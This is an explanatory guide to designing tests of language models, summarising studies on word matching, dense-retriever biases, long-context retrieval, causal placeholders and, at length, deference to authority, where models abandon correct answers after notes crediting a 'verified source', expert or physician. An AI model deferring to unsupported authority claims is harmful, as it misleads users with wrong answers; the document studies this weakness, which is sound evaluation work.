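"Mill Street" stays in all four sentences because a name has no synonym and each sentence has to identify the office. Each prompt contains only one of the sentences, so comparing the four cells shows how much the answer and the shared words each raise the chance of "6 p.m."

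A harder test pairs "Mill Street shuts its doors at 6 p.m." with the canteen sentence, now set at 5 p.m., in one prompt. A model that understands the sentences answers "6 p.m.", and one that follows shared words answers "5 p.m." As before, the tester runs both orders, swaps the times and tries token-matched paraphrases. Fitch's copy-phrase tests do not cover this case because they varied the words that passages share with each other, not the words that passages share with the question.

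In an early experiment with real web pages, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 on contentious questions, including whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each prompt contained one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and the researchers counted how often the model gave each paragraph's answer. The model chose a paragraph's answer much more often when the paragraph began with a line that said it was about the question and then quoted the question. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had little effect or made the paragraph less successful, so relevance to the question counted for more than scholarly style. The control for each edit was adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the paragraph. The question was added at the beginning, so its position may explain part of its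 advantage.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated words from meaning more directly. They studied how four small open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, grade search results, using passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC evaluations. The models graded each passage from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They gave a higher grade than the human assessors in 45% to 67% of cases, and a lower one in only 5% to 12%.

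The researchers then took passages that both the human assessors and the models had graded 0 and added one sentence to the beginning of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences and results were as follows.

| Insertion | Sentence | Grades afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions." | Mostly 1 or 2 for most models, rarely 3 |
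| Words only | "The terms goldfish and grow are shown together as an example of word grouping", with a few more words | About as high as for meaning only with Gemma, still mostly 0 with Qwen |
| Query only | "do goldfish grow." | Often 3. Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen changed less |

Gemma's results are the clearest sign of word matching, because a sentence that said nothing about goldfish raised its grades about as much as one that answered the query. The same sentence had little effect on Qwen's grades, so this weakness varies even among small models.

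The query had a larger effect than the words-only sentence, although both contain "goldfish" and "grow" and the query is much shorter. Neither the number of shared content words nor the added length can explain the difference. Perhaps the models treated the query as a heading, since web pages that open with a question usually answer it. The words-only sentence also describes its words as just an example, so a model might disregard them.

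It is less certain that the models under-recognise relevance when the words do not match, as Yu and colleagues conclude from the meaning-only grades. The rest of each passage was still irrelevant, so a 2 ("highly relevant") may be fairer than a 3. A small model may also not know that goldfish are cyprinids, members of the carp family. The experiment omits the remaining combination, a sentence that answers the query in the query's own words, such as "Goldfish keep growing all their lives". If that sentence also earned a 2, the missing words would not explain the grade.

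It also lacks a neutral sentence. Every passage started at 0, so grades could only rise, and some might have risen after any insertion. That is unlikely to explain Gemma's jump from 0 to 3, but it could explain some of the smaller changes.

### When the search never finds the answer

Many systems search a collection first and show the language model only the top results. The search often uses a *dense retriever*, which computes an embedding for the question and one for each document, then ranks the documents by how well their embeddings match the question's. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a document rank higher, using 250 questions with pairs of documents that both contained the answer.

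| Preference | Higher-scoring document | Lower-scoring document |
|---|---|---|
| Literal match | Spells a name as the question does ("Seyhun") | Uses another form ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Early position | Starts with the answer | Ends with the answer |
| Short document | Contains only the sentence with the answer | Adds the rest of the article |
| Repetition | Adds two sentences that name the subject | Adds two sentences that do not |

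The researchers report these preferences as *t*-statistics, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. For literal matches, the retriever Dragon+ had a *t* of 16.62. Because *t* grows with the number of pairs, here 250, we divide it by √250 to get the size of the effect. The average difference was 1.05 times the standard deviation of the differences, which is a large effect.

The researchers then combined the preferences. In each pair, one document repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence about the subject that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, but with four sentences on an unrelated topic before it and four after. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs.

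This result shows that the preferences can together outweigh the answer, but not how much each contributes. The document without the answer was shorter, named the subject earlier and more often, and was entirely about the subject. To measure each preference's effect separately, a tester could write the answer document in all 16 combinations of the four preferences and compare each version with the same competitor. The unrelated sentences make the test harsher than most real searches, where the text around an answer is usually on the same topic.

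The language model can do little when the retriever picks the wrong document. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the document with the answer. With the document that the retrievers preferred, it did about as well as with no document, and it did worse when that document also contained a false answer.

A search can also miss some of the facts a question needs. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, searched 609 news articles for answers to questions that each depend on two to four facts. The top ten excerpts included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. To test the language model alone, a tester should therefore put the passages directly into the prompt. When testing a whole system, the tester should save the search results for every question, because a wrong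 answer may mean the model never saw the right passage.

### Finding an answer that shares no words with the question

Words shared between the question and the text help a model more in long prompts, because it first has to find the relevant sentence. Many tests of long prompts hide a sentence in thousands of words of other text and ask about it. If the question repeats words from the sentence, a model can find it by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all of these matches. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a hidden sentence, "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and a question asking which character has been to Dresden. To connect them, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

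Modarressi and colleagues tested 12 models whose makers said they could handle at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on prompts under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens ten of them scored less than half as high as they had on short prompts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

GPT-4o's score in short prompts shows that it could make the connections, so it had difficulty making them in a long text. But models may lose accuracy in long prompts even when the words match. To measure the effect of the missing words, a tester would run the same lengths with a sentence that repeats the question's words, then subtract the accuracy lost with that sentence from the accuracy lost with the original.

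Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, while its score on another question-answering task fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. The newer but smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa.

The best large models have improved a lot. Banerjee and colleagues extended NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one question, the model has to name the character who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish, and the text says only that Stuart is vegan. In one version of the test, the researchers also hid a second sentence with a fact that helps connect the first to the question. These are the shares of prompts in which each model cited the main sentence.

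| Model | Cited the main sentence |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% |

So the best models can now find the answer when the question and the text share no key words, though many others still struggle. However, the test is narrow, as it uses only four main sentences, always placed in the middle of the text. The second sentence may also repeat a word from the question, which would make this version easier than the original NoLiMa. In the version with a single hidden sentence, the request for citations also raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points in texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, so these models must have made a fair number of mistakes without it.

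Retrievers do much worse on such questions. In the million-character text, the search had to return more than 202,000 characters to include all the evidence for the questions that needed an extra reasoning step, like the one about brandade.

Shared words may also help a model remember something that nobody has asked about. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models give timely reminders. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and much later says that the taxi has arrived. In three of the five types of task, the two statements share no content words in more than 94% of cases, and GPT-4o's success rate collapsed as the conversation grew. On tasks where the user sets a rule and later breaks it, the statements share content words in 95% of cases, and the success rate stayed at about 90%, even at 100,000 tokens. The researchers attribute the difference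 to the shared words, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and a broken rule may be easier to notice than a forgotten object. A version in which the user breaks the rule in different words would help show whether the shared words matter.

### Replacing meaningful names with placeholders

Another way to test for word matching is to replace meaningful words with placeholders. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) did this to names in questions about cause and effect, so that "smoking" became "X1" and "cancer" became "X2". The questions came from three benchmarks. CLadder contains yes-or-no questions that supply the relevant probabilities. CRASS contains questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE contains questions about the likely cause or effect of an everyday event. The table shows average accuracy before and after the replacement.

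| Benchmark | Models of up to 14 billion parameters | Models of 70 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

Yu and Zhou see little evidence in these results that the models reason about causal structure. But the researchers replaced every noun in CRASS and e-CARE, which removes information that anyone would need to answer. Suppose an item says "The glass fell on the tiles" and asks whether the glass shattered or melted. After the replacement, an X1 falls on an X2. Even a person who understands causes would have to guess whether X1 shattered or melted, and would do no better than the model.

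CLadder is a fairer test, because its questions supply numbers that should determine the answer whatever the names are. In one question, patients assigned a drug treatment are 40 percentage points less likely to have a sister than patients who were not, and 5 points more likely to have low cholesterol. The question is whether having a sister raises the chance of low cholesterol. If the treatment affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister, the effect is 5 / −40, which is negative. The correct answer is therefore no, which is also the common-sense answer. Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" with 98.8% confidence, but switched to "yes" with 54.7% confidence when placeholders replaced some of the words. This suggests that it had relied on common sense and not on the numbers.

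Even on CLadder, some replacements damaged the question. In an item about whether certain drugs cause freckles, "X3" stands for freckles in the evidence, but the question asks about "X2", which stands for "treatment" elsewhere in the item, so no one could answer it from the numbers. In another, the evidence still describes people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X2 coffee". These two items and the one about the sister are the examples Yu and Zhou print, chosen for their large drops in confidence, so they don't show how common the fault is. But some of the lost accuracy must come from questions that no longer make sense.

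Better evidence comes from a part of CLadder that uses invented words instead of familiar ones. The placeholders made almost no difference there, which the researchers take as confirmation that familiar words had been helping the models. The lack of a drop proves little, because the models were already close to chance and their accuracy could hardly fall further. The low scores are stronger evidence, because the models could not use the numbers even though the invented words left them intact.

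The models also had to answer immediately, with no chance to calculate first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

Relying on common sense is also different from matching words between a passage and a question. Replacing a word with the same placeholder in both leaves the number of shared words unchanged. If accuracy then drops, this shows that the model had used what the word means or what it remembers about it, which users often want it to do.

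A tester can separate misleading associations from missing information by replacing the names with other familiar ones for which common sense suggests the wrong answer. In the cholesterol question, "having a sister" could become "eating less fat", with the same numbers. Common sense would then suggest yes, but the correct answer, calculated from the numbers, would still be no. Over many such items, a model that only lacks information should score about 50%, and one that follows its associations should score well below that.

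### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) keeps the meaningful words the same and changes the causal question. In one pair of questions, the first asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the second asks whether the monsoon causes both (yes). Other pairs use the same two sentence patterns with the answers reversed, so a model cannot get the answer from the pattern alone.

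The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. A model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would always be wrong. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test questions for each causal structure. In a confounder, one event causes the other two; in a chain, each event causes the next; and in a collider, two events cause the third.

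| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with reasoning steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps gradually removed from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The low scores after answer-only training fit better with a model that learned little from the answers than with one that matched by similarity, which is Wang and colleagues' explanation. A model that mainly matched by similarity would score far below 50%, and this one never did. The gains from reasoning steps are large, but each step in the training data states the causal structure in a fixed form just before the answer. The model may have learned to recognise which form a question calls for, a skill that is useful but narrower than general causal reasoning.

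They also added irrelevant text before the reasoning steps. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 percentage points for the model trained on full reasoning steps and 9.2 points for the one trained with the steps gradually removed. The text was the same for every question and had nothing to do with causes, so the losses show that it distracted the models, which can happen without word matching.

Such pairs also work in a test battery without training. In the office example, the tester could ask whether the office closes before the bank and, separately, whether the bank closes before the office, giving the same notes each time. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model that responds to the words alone and says "yes" to both questions would get half the questions right but none of the pairs, while random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

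## Does the model defer to a source because of its authority?

In the office prompt, the official notice has both better evidence and a more impressive header than the visitor comment. To test the header alone, the tester keeps the evidence the same in every prompt and adds a short note that gives a time. For example, every prompt could contain the door log, which shows staff locking up at 6 p.m., followed by one of these notes.

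| Note | Right time | Wrong time |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed | The office closes at 6 p.m. | The office closes at 5 p.m. |
| Low authority | A visitor says the office closes at 6 p.m. | A visitor says the office closes at 5 p.m. |
| High authority | The Facilities Department says the office closes at 6 p.m. | The Facilities Department says the office closes at 5 p.m. |

A seventh prompt has no note and shows what the model answers from the log alone. Comparing that answer with the answers to the unattributed notes shows the effect of mentioning a time, and comparing the answers to the visitor's and the department's notes shows the effect of authority. Recency could explain the difference in Fitch's experiment, but it can't here because the notes have no dates.

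Using both right and wrong endorsements helps distinguish deference from distraction. A model may lose accuracy after a wrong endorsement because it defers to the source or because any extra line distracts it. After a right endorsement, deference would raise accuracy, while distraction would still lower it.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, used both kinds. They added a sentence of the form "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]" to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Eleven small open models answered nine versions of each question. One version left the sentence out, and the other eight paired each of four personas with the right answer and with a wrong one. The medical personas ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The table shows how two models' accuracy on MedQA changed, in percentage points.

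| Model (accuracy without endorsement) | Endorser | Right endorsement | Wrong endorsement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (54.3%) | First-year student | −12.7 | −1.9 | −10.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (54.3%) | Physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (25.7%) | First-year student | +30.9 | +22.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (25.7%) | Physician | +73.6 | −17.4 | 91.0 |

The gap, which is accuracy after right endorsements minus accuracy after wrong ones, measures how closely the answers followed the endorser. It is far larger for the physician than for the student in both models, which is strong evidence that the title mattered. DeepSeek was not following the student, and may have avoided the student's answers, because its accuracy fell 1.9 points after the student's wrong endorsements and even more after the right ones. With wrong endorsements alone, the 1.9-point drop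 would have looked like slight deference.

Qwen's accuracy rose by 22 points when a student endorsed a *wrong* answer, which deference can't explain. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, before the models had written anything. Qwen normally reasons before it answers, and without that step it scored about as well as chance. Perhaps any added line made it more likely to produce a sensible letter. The researchers conclude that reasoning doesn't keep a model from deferring to authority, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

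### Keeping the claim the same

Prompt variants that test deference to authority need to word the claim the same way for every source. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested notes of increasing authority on trivia questions.

| Strength | Note |
|---|---|
| Hedged | One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y. |
| Assertive | It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y. |
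| Verified | According to the verified source, it is X. |

In all five open models, the hedged note changed the fewest answers and the verified note changed the most. However, the wording of the notes also becomes more certain, and "might be" is a weaker reason to switch than "is", regardless of the source. Also, only the first two notes explicitly reject the right answer.

For Gemma 4, mentioning a verified source seems to have mattered more than sounding certain. The model answered wrongly about 13% of the time after a hedged note and 21% after an assertive one, but 66% after a weakly worded note that mentioned a verified source. A cleaner series of prompts would keep "the answer is X" throughout and change only the name of the source.

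Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, controlled for how tempting the wrong answer was by using the same wrong option in every misleading version of a question. They used 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages. Each question had 11 versions: one with no note, one with an irrelevant sentence, seven that endorsed the wrong option and two that endorsed the right one.

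These results include only questions that the model had answered correctly without a note. The note "A subject expert chose option X" changed 41.1% of these answers to the wrong option, and "Most people who saw this question chose option X" changed 12.5%. The expert note had the larger effect on all four models, from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma 4. The restriction to correct answers matters because models also choose the wrong option without a note. Across four kinds of source, GPT-5.4 gave the endorsed wrong answer 21.4% of the time overall, but only 10.1% of the time on questions it had first answered correctly.

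Their prompts still have a wording problem, which they acknowledge. The expert "chose" an option but the student "guessed" one, so the student's smaller effect on most models may come from the verb. They also don't report how often the irrelevant sentence moved a right answer to the same wrong option. Without that baseline, small effects could be ordinary instability, such as the 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers that another AI assistant's choice changed. The difference between the expert's effect and the majority's is probably too large to be explained this way.

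Content is harder to hold fixed in a conversation because people with different roles usually say different things. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reused conversations in which two copies of a model discussed which of two texts was better, and changed only the second speaker's label, from "General Public" to a role such as "Judge". With GPT-4o on one dataset, the second speaker's verdict matched the first speaker's opening verdict 91.3% of the time when the second speaker was labelled "General Public" and 53.8% when it was labelled "Judge". The label changed the judgement of the model that carried it, so a test of deference should label the source and keep the answering model's own role the same.

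### A verified source against a confident user

In their main experiment, Kumar and Chopra added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" to trivia questions that listed two possible answers. The models replied in a short sentence. Without the note, Qwen3.5 correctly named green as the third colour of the Hungarian flag, but it said blue when the note gave that answer. The table shows how often the note changed answers that were correct without it.

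| Model | Wrong without a note | Right answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Grok's result is the most striking because it made few errors without the note but gave up most of its right answers with it. OLMo-3.1 was wrong more than half the time with two answers to choose from, so many of its right answers were probably guesses that the note could easily change. Gemini was the only model that the note hardly affected. The researchers' program could not read about 23% of Gemini's answers, but this share was the same with and without the note.

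The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The verified source flipped 44.7% of GPT-5.4's right answers here, while the subject expert in Ravikiran and Vohra's test flipped 17.0%. Differences in the questions, the answer format or the name of the source could explain the gap. The placement of the endorsement also matters. In a further test by Kumar and Chopra, Qwen3.5 answered wrongly 84.9% of the time when the endorsement was an inserted note, and 41.0% when it was in a block presented as a retrieved document. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 98.4% and 70.3%. A system that searches for documents may therefore be less vulnerable than the main results suggest.

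The researchers also compared the source with a user who claims to be "a domain expert" and "pretty sure" of the wrong answer. The source raised Grok's share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, and the user raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the source raised that share by 34.5 points and the user lowered it by 3.1. Qwen3.5 and OLMo-2, however, responded similarly to both, and the user's effect on Qwen3.5 was 85% as large as the source's.

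This comparison changes more than the speaker, because the user makes a hedged claim after the question and the source makes a confident one before it. Kumar and Chopra therefore tried prompts that attribute the same quoted claim to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". They compared these with a version of the original wording, in which the user claims expertise but is only "pretty sure".

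| Model | Source minus user, original style | Source minus user, same quoted claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86.5 points | 50.0 points |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 58.8 points | 34.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34.8 points | 20.1 points |

The difference shrank by 42% in all three models, a surprisingly uniform result for unrelated models. A large part of the original difference evidently came from the wording. Moving the note from after the answer options to before the question had little effect. The source is still a verified expert while the user has no credentials, so the remaining difference could be due to expertise. Adding a user who is a verified expert and an outside source who is not would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being an outside source.

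### Changing the model's activations

With open models, researchers can also test the distinction without changing the prompt. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which it updates layer by layer. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations at one layer over prompts with a wrong endorsement by the source, and subtracted the average over prompts without one. They called the resulting direction in activation space the source direction, and calculated a user direction in the same way.

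To remove a direction *v*, scaled to length one, from the activations *h*, they computed

h′ = h − (h · v) v

This deletes only the part of *h* that lies along *v*. If the model needs that part to follow the source, it should go back to its own answer. As a control, they removed an "assistant" direction, which separates the model's usual manner from the way it plays other characters. The table shows the change in wrong answers, in percentage points.

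| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing a direction reduced deference most for the type of endorsement that direction came from. The result for OLMo-3.1 is less clear, because removing the source direction reduced deference to the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. Removing the assistant direction had little effect in any of the three models.

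The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.995 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). In GPT-OSS, they are about six degrees apart, yet removing one has a surprisingly different effect from removing the other. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a large shared part encodes that someone has endorsed an answer and a small remainder encodes who it was, but they did not isolate the two parts.

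Their second intervention comes closer to doing so. They took the difference between the source and user activations, removed the part common to both endorsements, and added the result to the activations for the words of the note. Shifting a source prompt towards "user" eliminated 55% to 61% of the difference in wrong answers between the two speakers. Shifting a user prompt towards "source" increased deference to the user. The text of the prompt stayed the same, so distraction by different words can't explain these changes.

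The evidence covers only three models. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to the source by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction, so the researchers do not count this result as support. Gemma 4 often followed the source, but none of the directions they tried controlled this behavior reliably. They had no access to the activations of GPT-5.4, Grok or Gemini.

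### Two sources that disagree

An endorsement tests a source's influence against the answer the model would give by itself. If two sources disagree about an invented fact, the model has no stored answer, so its choice shows which source has more influence. *Whose Facts Win?* took this approach with 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities. It changed one fact at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables.

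They also invented the sources, because a real newspaper would bring its own reputation and political leaning. The invented sources were government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. They used tables because two passages of prose could differ in style. Each of 13 open models, all now fairly old, answered with the tables in both orders.

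The researchers calculated the preference for one source over another as

preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance when neither table has a source. If attributing A to a government agency and B to a social media user raises that chance to 75%, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 60% removes any preference for the answer itself or for the position of its table. As described earlier for percentages, a preference will look small on this scale if the model was already nearly certain of A.

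All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and government came first in the combined ranking. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for this test. The researchers asked all 13 models about 15 pairs of source types and features. In 38 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was significant but was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between tables.

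Repetition could overturn the ranking. The researchers tested one table from a government agency against three arrangements of extra support for the social media answer.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points |

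All the models came to favour social media over the government with either of the first two arrangements, but kept their original preference with the third. They responded mainly to the number of copies, even though two people who agree are better evidence than one person quoted twice. Instructing the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

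A set of prompts that tests authority therefore has to mention each answer equally often, or it will confound authority with repetition. The endorsement test needs an unattributed note for the same reason. "The Facilities Department says the office closes at 5 p.m." adds both an authority and a mention of 5 p.m., while the unattributed note adds only the mention.

Forcing a model to choose might create preferences it would not otherwise show. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the best answer when two invented tables disagree and neither has a source. Most models rarely used it. Without sources, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 3%, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%. Adding sources lowered this probability in some models and raised it in others. Eleven models still ranked the source types as they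 had in the forced-choice test, so forcing a choice did not create the ranking.

### When deferring is the right thing to do

People rely on official sources because they are often right, and a model that ignored them would be less useful. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, accuracy rose from about 49% without a note to 85% with a note in which an expert endorsed the right answer. The models had no way to detect that the researchers had made up the endorsements, so switching to the expert's answer was not always a mistake.

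How much a source should count depends on how often it is right. Suppose there are two possible answers. The model's own answer has probability *p* of being right, and a source that is right with probability *r* gives the other one. If the source and the model make their errors independently, Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of the source's answer as

(1 − p) / p × r / (1 − r)

These odds are above 1 when *r* is greater than *p*, so the model should switch if the source is more reliable than its own answer. The same holds with more options if errors are spread evenly among them. With two options, a source that is right 90% of the time should add ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2 nats, to the log-odds of the answer it gives, and a source that is right half the time should add nothing.

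By this rule, Qwen3.5 was wrong to change its answer about the Hungarian flag, since it should have been almost sure of it. On an obscure question where it had guessed, the same switch could be sensible. Counting flips alone treats both switches as failures. A tester can roughly estimate *p* for each item by running the prompt many times without a note.

Ravikiran and Vohra included three prompts that state how often the source is right. The table shows how many initially correct answers changed to the wrong option endorsed by the source under each prompt.

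| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma switched more than any other model when the source was most reliable, which alone would make it look the most gullible, but it almost ignored the least reliable source, as the rule recommends. Qwen gave up about a quarter of its right answers regardless of the source's record, so much of its deference was unwarranted. GPT-5.4 rarely switched, but like Qwen it made almost no use of the record. Its resistance to the 90% source would be justified only if it was more than 90% sure of most of these answers, and its overall accuracy without a note was 46%. The researchers did not measure the models' confidence, so this comparison with the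 rule is only approximate.

These prompts describe a source without naming it. To test whether a source's title influences the model more than its track record does, the tester can vary the two independently. In the office example, the note would come from either the department or a visitor, and would say that this source's past notes about closing times were right either 90% or 50% of the time.

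| What the model follows | Department, 90% | Department, 50% | Visitor, 90% | Visitor, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Defers | Defers | Does not defer | Does not defer |
| Record | Defers | Does not defer | Defers | Does not defer |

A model that uses a source's title only as a sign of reliability should stop relying on the title once the prompt gives the source's record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu use a related method in *What Counts as Evidence?*, where they swap records between sources.

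The tester can also vary the reason given for each claim. If the department and a visitor each state a time without giving a reason, preferring the department is reasonable. But if the department is "going by the bank next door" and the visitor has read the door log, a model that still prefers the department has ignored evidence in the prompt. Warranted deference should therefore weaken as the notes reveal more of their evidence, so the effects of authority and evidence should interact.

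Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, crossed four levels of each.

| Level | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymous Reddit user | Pilot study of 24 people with no control group |
| 2 | Dietitian at a community clinic | Survey of 380 people |
| 3 | Professor of epidemiology | Ten-year study of 12,400 people |
| 4 | World Health Organization | Randomised trial of 8,200 people, replicated by three laboratories |

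Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then read a counterclaim backed by one of the 16 combinations of source and study type and rated the original claim again. To test whether a famous source makes a weak study more persuasive, Qi and Lerman took only the two weakest kinds of study and counted how often the professor or the World Health Organization shifted the rating further than the Reddit user or the dietitian did. Averaged over the 12 claims, the share was 75% for GPT-4o and between 34% and 46% for Qwen3.5 9B, Grok-3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Ties did not count as larger shifts, so a share below 50% does not show that authority had no effect.

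Their main score is harder to interpret because it divides the shift in the rating by the product of the authority and evidence levels. A model that ignored both factors and moved two points in every cell would score 2 in the weakest cell and 0.125 in the strongest, so it would look most responsive to Reddit users with pilot studies. Some of Grok-3's scores for the Reddit user follow this pattern. They fall from 2.00 to 1.00, 0.67 and 0.50 as the evidence improves, though the rating shifts by two points each time. The undivided shifts would show the effects of authority and evidence better.

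The evidence also did not always support the counterclaim. Each model wrote its own counterclaims, and one of Qwen's was that glasses that block blue light have no measurable effect on eye strain. The strongest study reported a direct causal link between wearing the glasses and eye strain, which if anything contradicts that counterclaim. A model that read carefully should have found the counterclaim less convincing with the better study. Before running such a design, a tester should have someone read every combination and confirm that stronger evidence makes the endorsed answer more likely.

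A model might also weigh evidence differently depending on who has it. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) had models settle a dispute in which a professor and a student each claimed that the other had struck first, and varied which of them had a medical report. The models favoured protecting the student when the student had the report, but when the professor had it, they either protected both people or favoured the professor. Lee argues that authority therefore changes how models treat the same evidence.

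The results also fit a simpler account, in which the report always helps its holder by a fixed amount and being the student always helps by another fixed amount. The two effects would then reinforce each other in the first case and oppose each other in the second. Better evidence for an interaction comes from another of Lee's experiments, in which models gave a single sleeping bag to one of two injured people. Lee crossed their job titles with a medical report for one of them. The interaction could be calculated for five models and was significant in two, with opposite signs in those two.

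In that experiment, the titles and the report also affected whether the models chose anyone at all. Lee therefore kept refusals in the total when calculating how often each person got the sleeping bag. Dropping them would mean comparing different sets of runs in different cells, and Lee found that this could reverse the sign of the interaction.

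## What does the model do when the needed information is left out?

The office prompts so far have all included at least one closing time, so they show which cues affect a model's choice but not whether it detects that an answer is missing. A tester can check this by removing the closing time and keeping everything else the same. *Abstention* means saying that the question has no answer as posed, or asking for the missing information.

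The smallest useful set has three versions of one notice. Each has the heading "Official notice, Facilities Department, 2 November" and the question "What time does the Mill Street office close?"

| Version | Notice | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Staff lock the Mill Street office at 6 p.m. and set the alarm by the door. | 6 p.m. |
| Needed fact removed | Staff lock the Mill Street office and set the alarm by the door. | Abstain |
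| Irrelevant fact removed | Staff lock the Mill Street office at 6 p.m. and set the alarm. | 6 p.m. |

Each deletion removes three words, so if the model abstains more often without the time than without the position of the alarm, the shorter text can't be the reason. The source, the date and the words shared with the question stay the same, so any of these cues can still lead the model to answer.

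### Finding and removing the needed fact

To leave out the needed information in the original office prompt, the tester has to delete "6 p.m." from both the first sentence of the notice and the door log, as well as the visitor's "5 p.m." If only the visitor's time remains, a model that offers it as a doubtful answer has made reasonable use of weak evidence. The person who checks the variants should not have seen the complete version. If the facts are real, the tester should also make sure that the model can't answer without any notes.

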